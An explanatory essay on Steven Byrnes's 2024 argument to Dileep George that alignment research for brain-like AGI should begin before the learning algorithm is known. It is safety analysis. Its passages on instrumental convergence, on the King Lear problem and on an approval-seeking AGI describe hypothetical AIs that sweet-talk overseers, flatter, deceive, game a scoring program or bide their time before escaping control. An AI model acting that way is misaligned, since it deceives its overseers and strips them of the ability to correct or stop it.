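# Steven Byrnes's reply to Dileep George on doing AGI safety research in advance

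## What George said and what the two researchers agree on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers who think AGI is possible disagree about when to work on making it safe. Some expect AI to improve gradually and its problems to appear along the way, so that people can deal with each one then. Others think at least one question, what an AGI would want, needs an answer before anyone can build one.

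In July 2024 Steven Byrnes published a long reply to Dileep George, who builds AI inspired by the brain, arguing that AGI safety research should start early. George had argued for adjusting as we go in a podcast interview two months earlier. Byrnes works on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. His reply appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk.

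Byrnes picked George partly because both expected AGI to come from something other than today's chatbots, and they had roughly the same alternative in mind. Arguments about AGI often stall on whether chatbots will develop into AGI, and Byrnes hoped this shared view would keep the two of them from talking past each other.

### The two researchers

George is an electrical engineer by training. In 2005, while a PhD student at Stanford, he co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins to build AI based on a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He left in 2010 to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. Vicarious became known for software that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to block bots, after seeing far fewer examples than rival methods needed. Alphabet bought the company in 2022, and George moved to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

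In February 2026 he changed jobs again. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced that George would be Head of AI at Astera, a research institute Jed McCaleb co-founded, and would lead its AGI division. Astera has committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade. That is much less than the big AI companies spend, but a lot for a line of research that has mostly been outside the mainstream.

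On his LessWrong profile, Byrnes describes himself as a physicist by training and an AGI safety researcher with a particular focus on brain algorithms. He is also a research fellow at Astera, which now backs George as well. George wants to build brain-like AGI, and Byrnes wants him to wait. In his announcement, McCaleb says the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the AI researcher Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla will work closely with George, but he does not mention Byrnes.

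### What George has said

The interview is *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, a 72-minute episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, dated 11 May 2024. It was the fourth of five episodes on "AGI destinations". The podcast is about what should come after humanity, and Faggella asks his guests which futures they would like to see. George said he didn't want a successor at all. "We are building this for the service of humanity," he told Faggella. He granted that people could build AI in a way that makes humans obsolete, but he saw no reason to and did not want to.

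Byrnes focuses mainly on the other half of George's position. About 35 and 65 minutes into the interview, George suggests that if AI causes trouble during its gradual development, people will notice and adapt. He also says several times that AGI will not arrive infinitely fast. Both statements are Byrnes's paraphrases.

George had been saying similar things for years. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'*, George (2016) predicted that human-level AI would come slowly, through many years of work by teams of scientists, and that each step would be valuable in its own right. He imagined a robot that could treat Ebola patients or clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima, and expected its makers to show it off rather than hide it. If AI develops this way, AGI can't take anyone by surprise. He didn't think adaptation would happen by itself, and he agreed with economists who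 wanted government programs to soften the loss of jobs to automation.

George's view is roughly that AI will take a long time to develop and will do so in public. Small problems will come before big ones, so people can study real systems instead of guessing in advance what the big problems will look like. The builders also decide what to build, and they can choose to build tools. Holding back has a downside too, since George thinks very capable AI could help with climate change and disease. This is a reasonable position, and many technologies have developed in about this way.

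George has not softened his position much since. Onmanorama (2023) reported him telling an audience in Kochi that people should be "very optimistic about AI", though he also called himself a realist. In the winter of 2025–26, shortly before the move to Astera, he announced on Bluesky a blog post on "the risks of *not* building AGI". Its title seems to play on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

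A remark George made in March 2025 fits the gradual picture less well. He was arguing on Bluesky about whether some promising algorithms fail only because today's chips don't suit them, and he replied that, given enough money, building the right hardware was "purely an engineering problem". If he's right, a new algorithm that works could scale up rather quickly, leaving people less time to react.

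### What he has not said

Byrnes never quotes George saying that safety should wait until AGI exists, though his reply can easily give that impression. The phrase about crossing that bridge when we get to it comes from a list of seven responses that Byrnes imagines George might give. Byrnes admits that this part of the reply was tricky to write because he could not recall George ever discussing what an AGI would be motivated to do.

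George's record is also evidence against the careless reading. In the 2016 article, he mentions that he and his colleagues contributed to an open letter and a research document on the path to human-level AI, with topics ranging from the law on self-driving cars to methods for verifying software. The description fits the letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, circulated in January 2015. He later signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values.

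In the same article, George comes close to giving a view on motivation when he discusses the story of a robot that is told to dry up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans. He calls this very unlikely, because a robot clever enough to dry up the oceans would also be clever enough to understand why that would be a problem. He adds that scientists have to solve the research problem of making computers behave with common sense before they get even the first level of real AI.

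This is closer to a belief that nobody can achieve competence without solving safety than to a plan to put safety off. One of Byrnes's seven imagined responses is very similar, and he objects that understanding why people would mind something is different from minding it oneself, since a con artist understands why the victim will be upset.

George has a decent answer available. If a robot is already trying to do what its owner meant, better understanding will make it safer, and the ocean story fails. But someone has to give the robot that goal, and Byrnes disputes that this would happen without extra work.

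### The machine they both expect

Their main point of agreement is the *common cortical algorithm*, the hypothesis that the cortex uses one broadly uniform learning method for vision, movement, language and reasoning, and that its regions differ mainly in what information reaches them. Byrnes compares the anatomical differences between regions to the settings of a learning program or the layout of a neural network, and doesn't think they amount to different algorithms. He notes that the idea no longer surprises people, now that everyone has seen a single scaled-up learning algorithm do many things.

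If the hypothesis is true, whoever works out the algorithm has most of what they need to build a machine that learns as people do. Both men think the algorithm may be the missing ingredient for AGI.

They also divide the brain in a similar way. George calls the two parts the "new brain" and the "old brain", terms Byrnes presumes he got from Hawkins. Byrnes dislikes these labels and prefers his own. The *Learning Subsystem*, mainly the cortex, builds a model of the world over a lifetime. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies *innate drives*, which are built-in sources of reward and displeasure such as hunger, pain and the wish for company.

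When someone walks to a bakery, their Learning Subsystem holds the knowledge of the street, the opening hours and how to ask for bread. Their Steering Subsystem makes hunger unpleasant and eating pleasant, and without it that knowledge would go unused. In an AI, the counterpart of these innate drives is the reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens as good or bad. Byrnes expects AGI to work by model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to predict what its actions will lead to and then picks actions whose predicted results score well. The same ability to predict can serve very different goals, depending on the reward function.

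Finally, both researchers expect a different kind of AI to overtake large language models (LLMs), the kind behind today's chatbots and agents. Developers first train LLMs to predict text, then adjust them with further training. In *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*, George (2023) compared LLMs to airships. A reader on Numenta's forum summarized the airship approach as scaling up, adding power, and not worrying much about how natural flight works. In the comparison, OpenAI and its rivals are the large, successful zeppelin companies of the early 1900s. George and people like him are the Wright brothers, whose airplane performed far worse at first but later overtook the airships.

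George still sees some value in LLMs. He has said that they "understand in a way that's very different from how humans understand", and in October 2025 he described using AI to code a website for his comics as "magical" at times, for someone willing to settle for good enough.

Byrnes also often raises the possibility that LLMs will plateau, but he is less confident about it than George. In the comments under his reply, he put George among the people who predict a plateau with supreme confidence, and said that he expects one himself but isn't sure. The progress of LLMs since then has cast doubt on that expectation, but Byrnes's argument is still conditional on a plateau. By "AGI" in the reply, he means the machine that would exist if George were right. It would run on something like the cortical algorithm, contain no LLM, and be able to do innovative science or found and run a company by itself.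 He told a commenter that many alignment researchers who don't consider this the most likely future still give it more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to make it worth thinking through.

### Where they part

Starting from this shared picture, George wants to find out exactly how the cortical algorithm works. Byrnes worries that if George succeeds, people could learn how to build the Learning Subsystem of a very capable machine while nobody knows what to use as its Steering Subsystem. He is not against AGI existing someday.

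He calls this gap the *technical alignment problem*, the problem of how to build an AGI whose motivations are reliably docile or prosocial. A docile AGI would accept human direction, and a prosocial one would care about how people fare. Either might be enough. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to produce either in a brain-like AGI, and that studying the cortex more closely will basically not help, because the relevant human drives come mainly from elsewhere in the brain.

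Byrnes recommends *differential intellectual progress*, which means advancing the knowledge that makes a technology safe ahead of the knowledge that makes it powerful. He thinks researchers should find out how to shape an AGI's motivations before they work out the data structures and learning rules that let it build and use a model of the world. He would like George to apply his talent to the motivation problem first, and says he'd be happy for George to return to studying the cortex once that work is done.

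Byrnes is asking George to change the order of his research, which would not require a law. Their disagreement is not about regulation. In 2024, Byrnes was "basically unenthusiastic" about government limits on large training runs, and by his account so was George. Byrnes complains that people hear any mention of AGI safety as a plea for or against such limits.

George does not seem to have answered in public. Byrnes ended his reply by offering to work with him, but the discussion under it is between Byrnes and other readers, and George doesn't address the reply in his Bluesky posts from 2025 and early 2026. Byrnes has continued to write about the topic, publishing a new version of his introduction to brain-like AGI safety in January 2026 and long notes on giving AI human-like social drives that July.

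The closest thing to an answer is Astera's research plan, though McCaleb wrote it, not George. McCaleb writes that aligning current AI systems is an unsolved problem, and that nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values in situations their training didn't cover. This is consistent with Byrnes's view, but McCaleb treats it as a reason to build brain-inspired AI sooner, because he argues such systems would be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". He also promises open science, so other groups could use whatever the team discovers about the algorithm.

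Byrnes disputes that a system that thinks like a human will also care like one, and the plan does little to settle the question. The problems McCaleb lists for George's division are continuous adaptation, hierarchical memory, and working out which actions led to a reward when rewards are rare. The list covers how a system learns but not what it should be rewarded for.

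## Whether alignment research can start before the algorithm is known

Byrnes imagines seven replies from George, labeled A to G, and answers each one. Replies A to E would make safety research unnecessary if they were correct. Reply F is the hope that studying the cortex will make the answer obvious. It matters most here because it would justify what George is already doing. Reply G is that the research can wait, which is true only if people would get enough time and warning.

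### Reasons to skip the research

The simplest idea is to build the machine without motivation. Jeff Hawkins, George's co-founder at Numenta, has compared intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a goal without having goals of its own. Byrnes answers that people will want AGI to invent new fields of science and design factories. That takes planning and a lot of trial and error, and he thinks a machine will do it only if it wants the result, so somebody will give it motivation. He also thinks a machine without motivation would hardly learn. People get good at math partly because they are motivated to keep thinking about it and clear up their confusions.

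The point about factories seems right. The point about learning is weaker, because LLMs have learned an enormous amount by predicting text, with no obvious counterpart to curiosity. But curious people wrote that text, and a brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself.

Hawkins also sometimes suggests that good motives would appear unaided, while bad ones come from the old brain (B). Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are just as responsible for generosity as for the urge to dominate. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games by learning a model of each game and planning with it. If its programmers fixed the reward at zero, MuZero could still compare possible moves, but none would ever earn anything, so it would have no basis for choosing. It would move at random forever and would not, for example, start helping the ghosts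 in Pac-Man. Byrnes wants anyone who expects kindness to emerge by itself to write out the program steps that would produce it.

This shows that a planner with no reward has no aims, but it doesn't rule out that a planner with some ordinary reward could become kind while pursuing it. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes how that might happen. It suggests that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that doing what someone else would like often feels good in itself, even when that person is a stranger. If so, an AI that got better at simulating people to follow their instructions might also come closer to caring about them.

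Byrnes would ask where the good feeling comes from. His own theory of compassion also begins with one person thinking about another's feelings, but in his theory a circuit outside the cortex makes that thought pleasant. High-functioning sociopaths can read other people well without caring about them. This supports his view, but we can't infer from it how often machines would turn out that way.

Byrnes uses sociopaths again to answer the idea that nobody will achieve powerful AI without first solving the motivation problem, and that nobody would run a callous AGI anyway (E). He associates this idea with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. In reply to the second claim, he points out that a callous AGI could still make money for its owner, as slaves who hate their master can while they watch for a chance to revolt.

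In January 2026, Byrnes explained in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* why developers might not notice the danger. Researchers train an AI agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, they turn it off, change the reward and try again. This works well today, so the impressive demonstrations and the profits would continue. It stops working once an AI can plan around the people who might turn it off.

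Another reply is that dangerous motives, such as a wish to avoid shutdown, will only appear if someone puts them in (C). The standard objection is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. Byrnes uses curiosity as his example because it sounds harmless. A curious AI wants new and interesting things to do, and it may notice that the humans in charge could fail to provide them. More control over its own situation would remove that risk. It therefore has a reason to sweet-talk the humans, or to get into a position where it no longer needs their permission, even though nobody programmed it to want power.

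Byrnes argues that this problem arises when an AI cares about how the world will be weeks, months or years from now, because gathering options early then helps it get the future it wants. An AI with no such preferences might be safe, but he expects it to achieve very little, and a less careful company would build one that has them. Humans have preferences both about the future and about how to behave now, and he thinks a brain-like AGI might manage with a similar mix, but nobody knows how to produce it.

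The last of these replies (D) is that people already know how to give an AGI good motives. Byrnes attributes this view to Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, and says LeCun's plan won't work. If George has his own plan, Byrnes would like to see it in enough detail to check it.

### Whether studying the cortex would help

Engineers often learn how to make a machine safe only after they understand how it works. George could say the same about AGI. Byrnes doesn't think this argument is crazy, but he thinks George is studying the wrong part of the brain.

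In Byrnes's view, the cortex learns from scratch, starting out like a neural network with random settings and gaining everything useful from experience. Since the innate drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, a complete description of the cortex would show programmers how the machine learns but would not specify its reward function. Neuroscientists can study the hypothalamus before the cortical algorithm is known, and they have already found small groups of cells in rodents that drive aggression and others that drive parenting. Researchers can also start studying how planning and reward fit together, since they know roughly how this works in existing software.

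Scientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. The January revision lists Pinker, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would probably reject the idea. If evolution built some concepts into the cortex, part of the machinery for social feeling might be there too, and cortex research would be more useful than Byrnes thinks. But Byrnes counts George among those who would probably accept learning from scratch, so George can't easily make this objection. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees with Byrnes and expects some of the most relevant ideas for alignment to come from studying how the steering system trains the learner.

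A more serious difficulty is writing a reward function for a learner without knowing how it will represent concepts. A drive like hunger is easy, since a program can check a battery level. For compassion, the program has to reward the machine for thinking that someone is happy. That thought is an unlabeled pattern in a huge learned model, and its location may differ from machine to machine.

The AGI's concepts of human emotions need labels that the reward function can read, and Byrnes (2026) discusses how to add them in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. One option is to copy the brain by giving the AGI emotions of its own and using its model of those to find the right concepts. Another is to let the AGI watch a lot of video of people, then have programmers search its model for the emotion concepts and label them. He leans toward the second option.

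This is a problem for Byrnes's argument against George. A learned model is much easier to search if you know how it stores things, and Byrnes would like George to leave that kind of knowledge for later. His 2024 claim that cortex research would "basically not help" with alignment looks too strong.

Byrnes can point out that evolution solved the same problem. Genes can't specify in advance where a particular child's cortex will store the idea of a happy mother, yet most children come to care whether their mother is happy. But evolution had millions of years of selection on working brains, and nobody has a brain-like AGI to test reward functions on. It seems researchers can start designing a reward function now but probably can't finish it until they know more about the learning algorithm.

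Even if the algorithm were known, the search would be hard. Byrnes warned in January that such a model would have millions of entries and keep changing as the AGI learned, and that a company that kept pausing to check would lose to one that didn't. His July notes describe a related dilemma. If programmers keep training the AGI on labeled examples of good and bad, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the old labels will lose their meaning as the AGI's ideas change. He finds both options hard to accept but leans toward continuing the training.

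Work on drives could also speed up AGI. If Byrnes is right that a machine won't learn or accomplish much without motivation, then better reward functions will make machines more capable as well as safer. One of the few successes he credits to reward function design is a curiosity drive, which is useful to anyone building AGI. His favorite plan for alignment also relies on a machine that dislikes being confused. Compassion is a better research target for avoiding this speedup, because a company can build a very capable machine without it.

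Byrnes seems to recognize the difference, since in the revised series he gives reward function design four stars out of five as a research priority, and five when the work is aimed narrowly at alignment. Studying social drives first carries some risk, but it still looks less risky than studying the cortex first.

### What the early work has produced

Byrnes has been doing this research himself, so readers can judge his record. At the end of 2024, after years of effort, he published a sketch of how human social instincts might work. He proposed that a single brain circuit underlies both compassion and spite, and in 2025 he worked out its everyday effects.

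Two rewards matter most for AGI. *Sympathy Reward* is pleasure at thinking that a friend feels good, or displeasure at thinking that the friend feels bad. *Approval Reward* is the same response when the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes believes it grows into pride and the habit of following norms. The circuit reverses for enemies, making their suffering pleasant, and Byrnes would leave that part out of an AGI.

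By December 2025, Byrnes had two plans, which he called sketchy. One was to plant good desires in an AGI at some point in its training and hope they survive everything it learns afterward. The other was to put something like human social drives into its reward function. He worried that planted desires would clash with continual learning, and that human social drives might produce decent behavior only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power. He thought both plans had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. Alignment work in 2025 felt to him much slower and harder than neuroscience had in 2024.

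In the July notes, Byrnes develops the plan based on social drives, mostly by looking for ways it could fail. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it wants people to feel pleasure. Approval Reward should counter this by making the AGI care about people's wishes and about what kind of agent it is. But an AGI that wants approval can also get it through flattery or deception. Byrnes wavers on whether human honesty depends on a small chance of getting caught, which a superhuman AI wouldn't face. He ends up thinking that honesty based on pride could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

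Byrnes's current favorite plan is to build what he calls a truth-seeking disagreeable nerd, an AI that would read everything, work out what to do about the arrival of more powerful AI, and tell people its conclusions whether or not they wanted to hear them. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others look worse. He says he is still very far from a complete plan with tests for each assumption.

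A commenter on the notes proposed making the AI risk-averse, so that it would prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. This wouldn't require any theory of social drives. Byrnes replied that the same preference would encourage flattery, because an AI that accepts a future catastrophe in exchange for a sure payment now would also give advice that sounds good, collect the payment, and not mind that the advice won't work. They didn't resolve the disagreement.

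Researchers can work on alignment before the algorithm exists. Byrnes now has a specific theory of which human drives to copy, and he knows some failures to design against. But he has no reward function he trusts, and no one can test the theory on the kind of machine it is for. His slow progress is a reason to start early. It also makes it harder to believe that George would solve the problem in a few years and then go back to studying the cortex.

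### If LLMs get there first

Byrnes assumes that AGI will contain no LLM and that human researchers, not future LLMs, will invent it. One reader questioned this in the comments. He thought it possible that within a few years LLMs would be trained with about 10^29 arithmetic operations, and he could find no argument that would make him confident they would fall short. He said they might be clumsy but still just good enough to design a better kind of AI in another year or two.

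Byrnes didn't want to argue about the question, which he called a black hole that swallows too many conversations, and he thought his scenario likely enough to plan for. The reader then explained that he doubted anyone could know about a plateau in advance, but didn't consider one unlikely. This doubt weakens George's position more than Byrnes's, because George is very confident of a plateau and Byrnes isn't.

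Results from late 2026 have made a plateau less plausible. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's LLM (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In July, Byrnes had mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as something a company might have its brain-like AGI solve.

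In December Anthropic posted a paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reported that an internal model had found a counterexample and that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of the argument. Byrnes's definition of AGI includes doing innovative science, and this work seems to count.

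Byrnes responded to earlier results of this kind in the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, which he posted in July 2026. He compared them with mathematicians' collective progress from no number theory at all to some of the deepest theories in modern mathematics. He argued that an LLM absorbs that whole structure from human writing and adds a little at the end, and that mathematicians can follow the result using ideas they already have. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, worked out chess and Go for itself in a few days and went beyond centuries of human study. Byrnes believes LLMs can't do a certain kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", though he says he is stating this opinion without defending it.

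It is hard to say what would prove Byrnes wrong. He finds it tricky to turn the claim into predictions about what LLMs will be able to do. He has also explained that learning an unfamiliar subject on the fly is what matters, and that no particular task tests this cleanly, because the AI might already know how to do it. He could be right, but if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against the claim, other people have little reason to plan around it.

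A clearer test is Byrnes's example of an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. In January he thought LLMs fell comically short of this, though that judgment is already old.

The assumption that humans will invent AGI is also in doubt, since AI already does part of the work of AI research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini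 releases* (The News International, 2026).

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further. All its contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. These accounts differ on how much AI contributes today, but it no longer seems safe to assume that humans will invent the next kind of AI alone.

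How much Byrnes's argument weakens depends on which of its assumptions is wrong. If AGI turns out to be an LLM, the MuZero example is much weaker, because an LLM picks up something like human goals from human text before anyone gives it a reward. Byrnes accepts this. A model trained only to predict text might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, that kind of prediction can lead to action. The claim that people already know how to instill good motives also becomes more plausible, since developers have methods that work fairly well on today's models. His point about the hypothalamus hardly applies to an LLM.

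Instrumental convergence applies to any AI that cares enough about the future, so it doesn't depend on LLMs plateauing. The point that a callous AI can be profitable doesn't depend on that either.

More of the argument may apply again as developers change how they train LLMs. In the July post, Byrnes credits the relative decency of LLMs to their imitation of people. He expects reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to improve reasoning, to dilute that influence and make the models more ruthless. He estimates that even if this training took half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. Commenters objected that a small amount of information could still reshape a model's goals, and he largely agreed. He also thinks that if so little reinforcement learning already causes visible problems, that is a bad sign for models trained with more.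 In August he published a follow-up post linking four kinds of LLM misalignment to four training objectives.

If LLMs invent brain-like AGI instead, the motivation problem is the same, but the advice to George changes. His holding back would delay the cortical algorithm much less if thousands of LLMs doing research could find it without him, and whoever ran them would need a reward function sooner.

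## Whether there would be enough time and warning

Even if alignment research can start now, leaving it for later might be reasonable. Byrnes agrees with George that AGI won't arrive infinitely fast, but he doesn't find this reassuring. A supernova's energy is also finite, but a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how many years people would have to react, and whether they would notice when those years began.

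### The reaction window

AGI may be decades away, but Byrnes thinks people would waste most of that time, because nobody reacts to an algorithm that doesn't do anything impressive yet. The time that counts is the *reaction window*, which opens when the new algorithms have overtaken LLMs and every other kind of AI, and are causing new problems that everyone can see. It closes when they can escape human control for good. Byrnes thinks the window might last a couple of years, but it could plausibly be zero.

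Byrnes uses George himself as an example. In 2024 George believed he was laying the foundations of AGI, and Byrnes was pretty sure George's algorithms held the record on a benchmark or two. Yet hardly any AI researchers were following his work, let alone politicians. To get noticed, a new algorithm would have to use language much better than LLMs, or control robots much better than the best existing software. Byrnes expects nearly all the insights and engineering needed for AGI to come before that point. As LLMs improve, a new algorithm also has to be more capable before it stands out, which leaves less time between people noticing it and AGI.

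George is less obscure now that Astera backs him, and Astera's promise of open science should let outsiders follow his progress. But people who watch for progress toward AGI aren't necessarily preparing for its dangers.

A weaker version of the algorithm would presumably come first. It might be slow and full of gaps, and companies might use it to improve their LLMs, which would give researchers something to study before the finished version existed. In 2025, Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then suddenly unlock massive new capabilities. His exceptions included wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. One reader hoped brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, because watching a machine teach itself might make people take the danger seriously. A weaker version seems likely enough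 that it is hard to believe researchers would have no time to study it, but they might have only a few years.

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up dates, that alignment needs eight years of research, brain-like AGI starts causing obvious trouble in 2034, and by 2036 it can escape human control. Researchers who wait for the trouble have only two years, so they finish six years too late. Researchers who started in 2024 finish in 2032, before most people have noticed a problem.

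With a 15-year window, AGI can't escape until 2049. Researchers who wait until 2034 to start would finish in 2042, seven years before then. George would be right, and the people who started early could have spent the decade on something else. Waiting works whenever the window is at least as long as the research takes.

The example treats every year of research as equally useful, which is too simple. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, weighs reasons to work early against reasons to work late. One reason to work late is nearsightedness, meaning that people see a problem more clearly when it is close, so more of the early work is wasted. This applies to Byrnes, who has no brain-like AGI to test a reward function on. If each year before 2034 is worth half as much as a later one, the ten early years count as five, and the two years of the window make seven.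 The people who started early still miss the deadline, but by one year instead of six.

Other considerations favor starting early. Choosing a direction, building skills and bringing others into the field are more useful the sooner people do them. Ord also considers serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished. Visible trouble would attract money and talent, and four times as many researchers could, in principle, do eight years of work in two, but not if each step depends on the last. Some of Byrnes's own work had to be done in sequence, since he spent years on a theory of human social instincts before he could look for the ways an AGI with similar drives might fail.

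Nobody knows the real dates. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that plans for AI should take this uncertainty seriously, which here means giving some weight to both the short window and the long one. Early research wastes some effort if the window is long, but waiting could be a disaster if it is short, so a modest chance of a short window is enough to justify some people starting now. It doesn't follow that George has to be one of them.

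### How fast AGI could learn and spread

If AGI works like a brain, Byrnes expects it to go from random settings to the competence of an adult in months, rather than taking five years to reach the level of a five-year-old. A machine could read, brainstorm and watch videos perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and it could practice many physical skills in a sped-up simulation. It can't speed up a conversation with a human, but ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned.

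Twenty years of experience would take two years at ten times human speed and about ten weeks at a hundred times. Byrnes's estimate of months therefore holds only if the speedup is at the top of his range or if copies can combine their learning without losing much. Programmers do something similar when they train neural networks on many chips at once, but nobody knows how well it would work with the cortical algorithm.

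Byrnes also expects companies to switch the equipment they built for today's AI, and the experts who run it, to the new algorithm. His best guess is that existing chips would be enough for tens to hundreds of millions of AGIs running at human speed and learning as they go, though he says this is hard to know with any confidence. In 2025 he guessed that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train an AGI from scratch. A reader estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If so, small groups could afford to experiment.

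But the chips might not suit the algorithm. Even if better hardware is only an engineering problem, as George has argued, building it would take time. A delay of a few years while companies built new factories would greatly lengthen a window that Byrnes puts at a couple of years.

Byrnes also thinks AGI could threaten people before robots can run an economy without human help. He points out that Stalin couldn't have beaten the rest of Russia in a fight, and didn't need to, because he won allies and gave orders. In any case, Byrnes expects the robots to come quickly. People learn to operate a remote-controlled robot in hours. If AGIs can do the same, a robot body could fill almost any physical job and might sell for more than $100,000. He thinks car factories would switch to making robots by the tens of millions.

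Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then reorganize their work around them. Productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

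Byrnes's strongest reply to the robot forecast, from 2025, is that humans don't need a new brain design for every job. Someone who takes over a restaurant can learn the business by running it. An AGI that learned this way wouldn't need a separate development project for each industry, which would remove one of the main causes of delay. But hospitals would still want trials, and owners would still have to decide whether to trust the machine.

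Slow adoption also protects people less if an AGI can get more money and computers without anyone choosing to provide them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods could improve suddenly. They are less worried than Byrnes because they think the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI. They also doubt that a single breakthrough algorithm can learn efficiently in every setting. George can't use that argument, because he is looking for roughly such an algorithm. Their description of AI researchers crowding around popular ideas and neglecting neural networks for decades supports Byrnes's claim that important work can go unnoticed.

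### How long alignment could take

The eight years in the example could be too few. Byrnes thinks alignment may take a long time even once people have AGIs to experiment on, and he explains one reason in a 2023 post about LeCun's plan. Suppose programmers train a scoring program to recognize happy people, and reward an AI whenever the score is high. The AI might find that it enjoys films of happy people, then start editing its own and discover that certain strange textures score higher than any real person. Because the AI is looking for whatever scores best, it will tend to find mistakes in the scoring program that the testers missed.

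Researchers have long tried to make programs reliable when someone deliberately feeds them strange inputs, without success so far. Some other approaches to alignment might require a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, which Byrnes thinks is decades away. For others, nobody has a theory that would show whether they had worked.

In the same post, Byrnes answers people who want to deal with safety problems only when they arise. LeCun's paper has only a few vague sentences about motivation, which might seem reasonable because it is an early sketch of a brain-inspired AI and treats every part briefly. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species that gave the same cursory attention to whether the species would care about humans.

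The comparison is a little unfair, since researchers can switch off an early AI more easily than they can get rid of a species. But it explains why Byrnes treats motivation differently from the other parts. A robot with faulty vision bumps into things and its makers fix it, but if the fault is in its motivation, it may work very well and pursue goals its makers didn't intend.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that AI has progressed fairly smoothly. He thinks AI will probably speed up its own development at some point, but he expects this to take years, because the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient. He also thinks an AI that greatly speeds up work on capabilities could do the same for alignment, as long as companies are willing to devote computing power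 to it. In the worked example, eight years of research might then fit into two calendar years.

Shah says people could do some preparation for automated alignment research, but he would mostly rather do other useful work now and "just adapt" when the time comes. He still favors doing safety research now, because he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of effort and thinks researchers can already make progress on problems such as overseeing systems more capable than themselves. They can make that progress because they have LLMs to practice on. If AGI comes from a different algorithm, as Byrnes assumes, they may have much less to practice on before the window opens.

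### Whether the danger would show

If an AGI has bad motives and is clever enough, it will behave well while people can still stop it, and act only when it expects to win. Byrnes calls this the *King Lear problem*, after the two daughters who flatter Lear until he gives them his kingdom and then turn on him. People who plan a coup or a prison breakout don't have to begin with a hopeless attempt and work their way up. The danger can therefore grow for years without causing any trouble. In the worked example, nobody would see a problem in 2034, the first sign would come in 2036, and the window would be zero.

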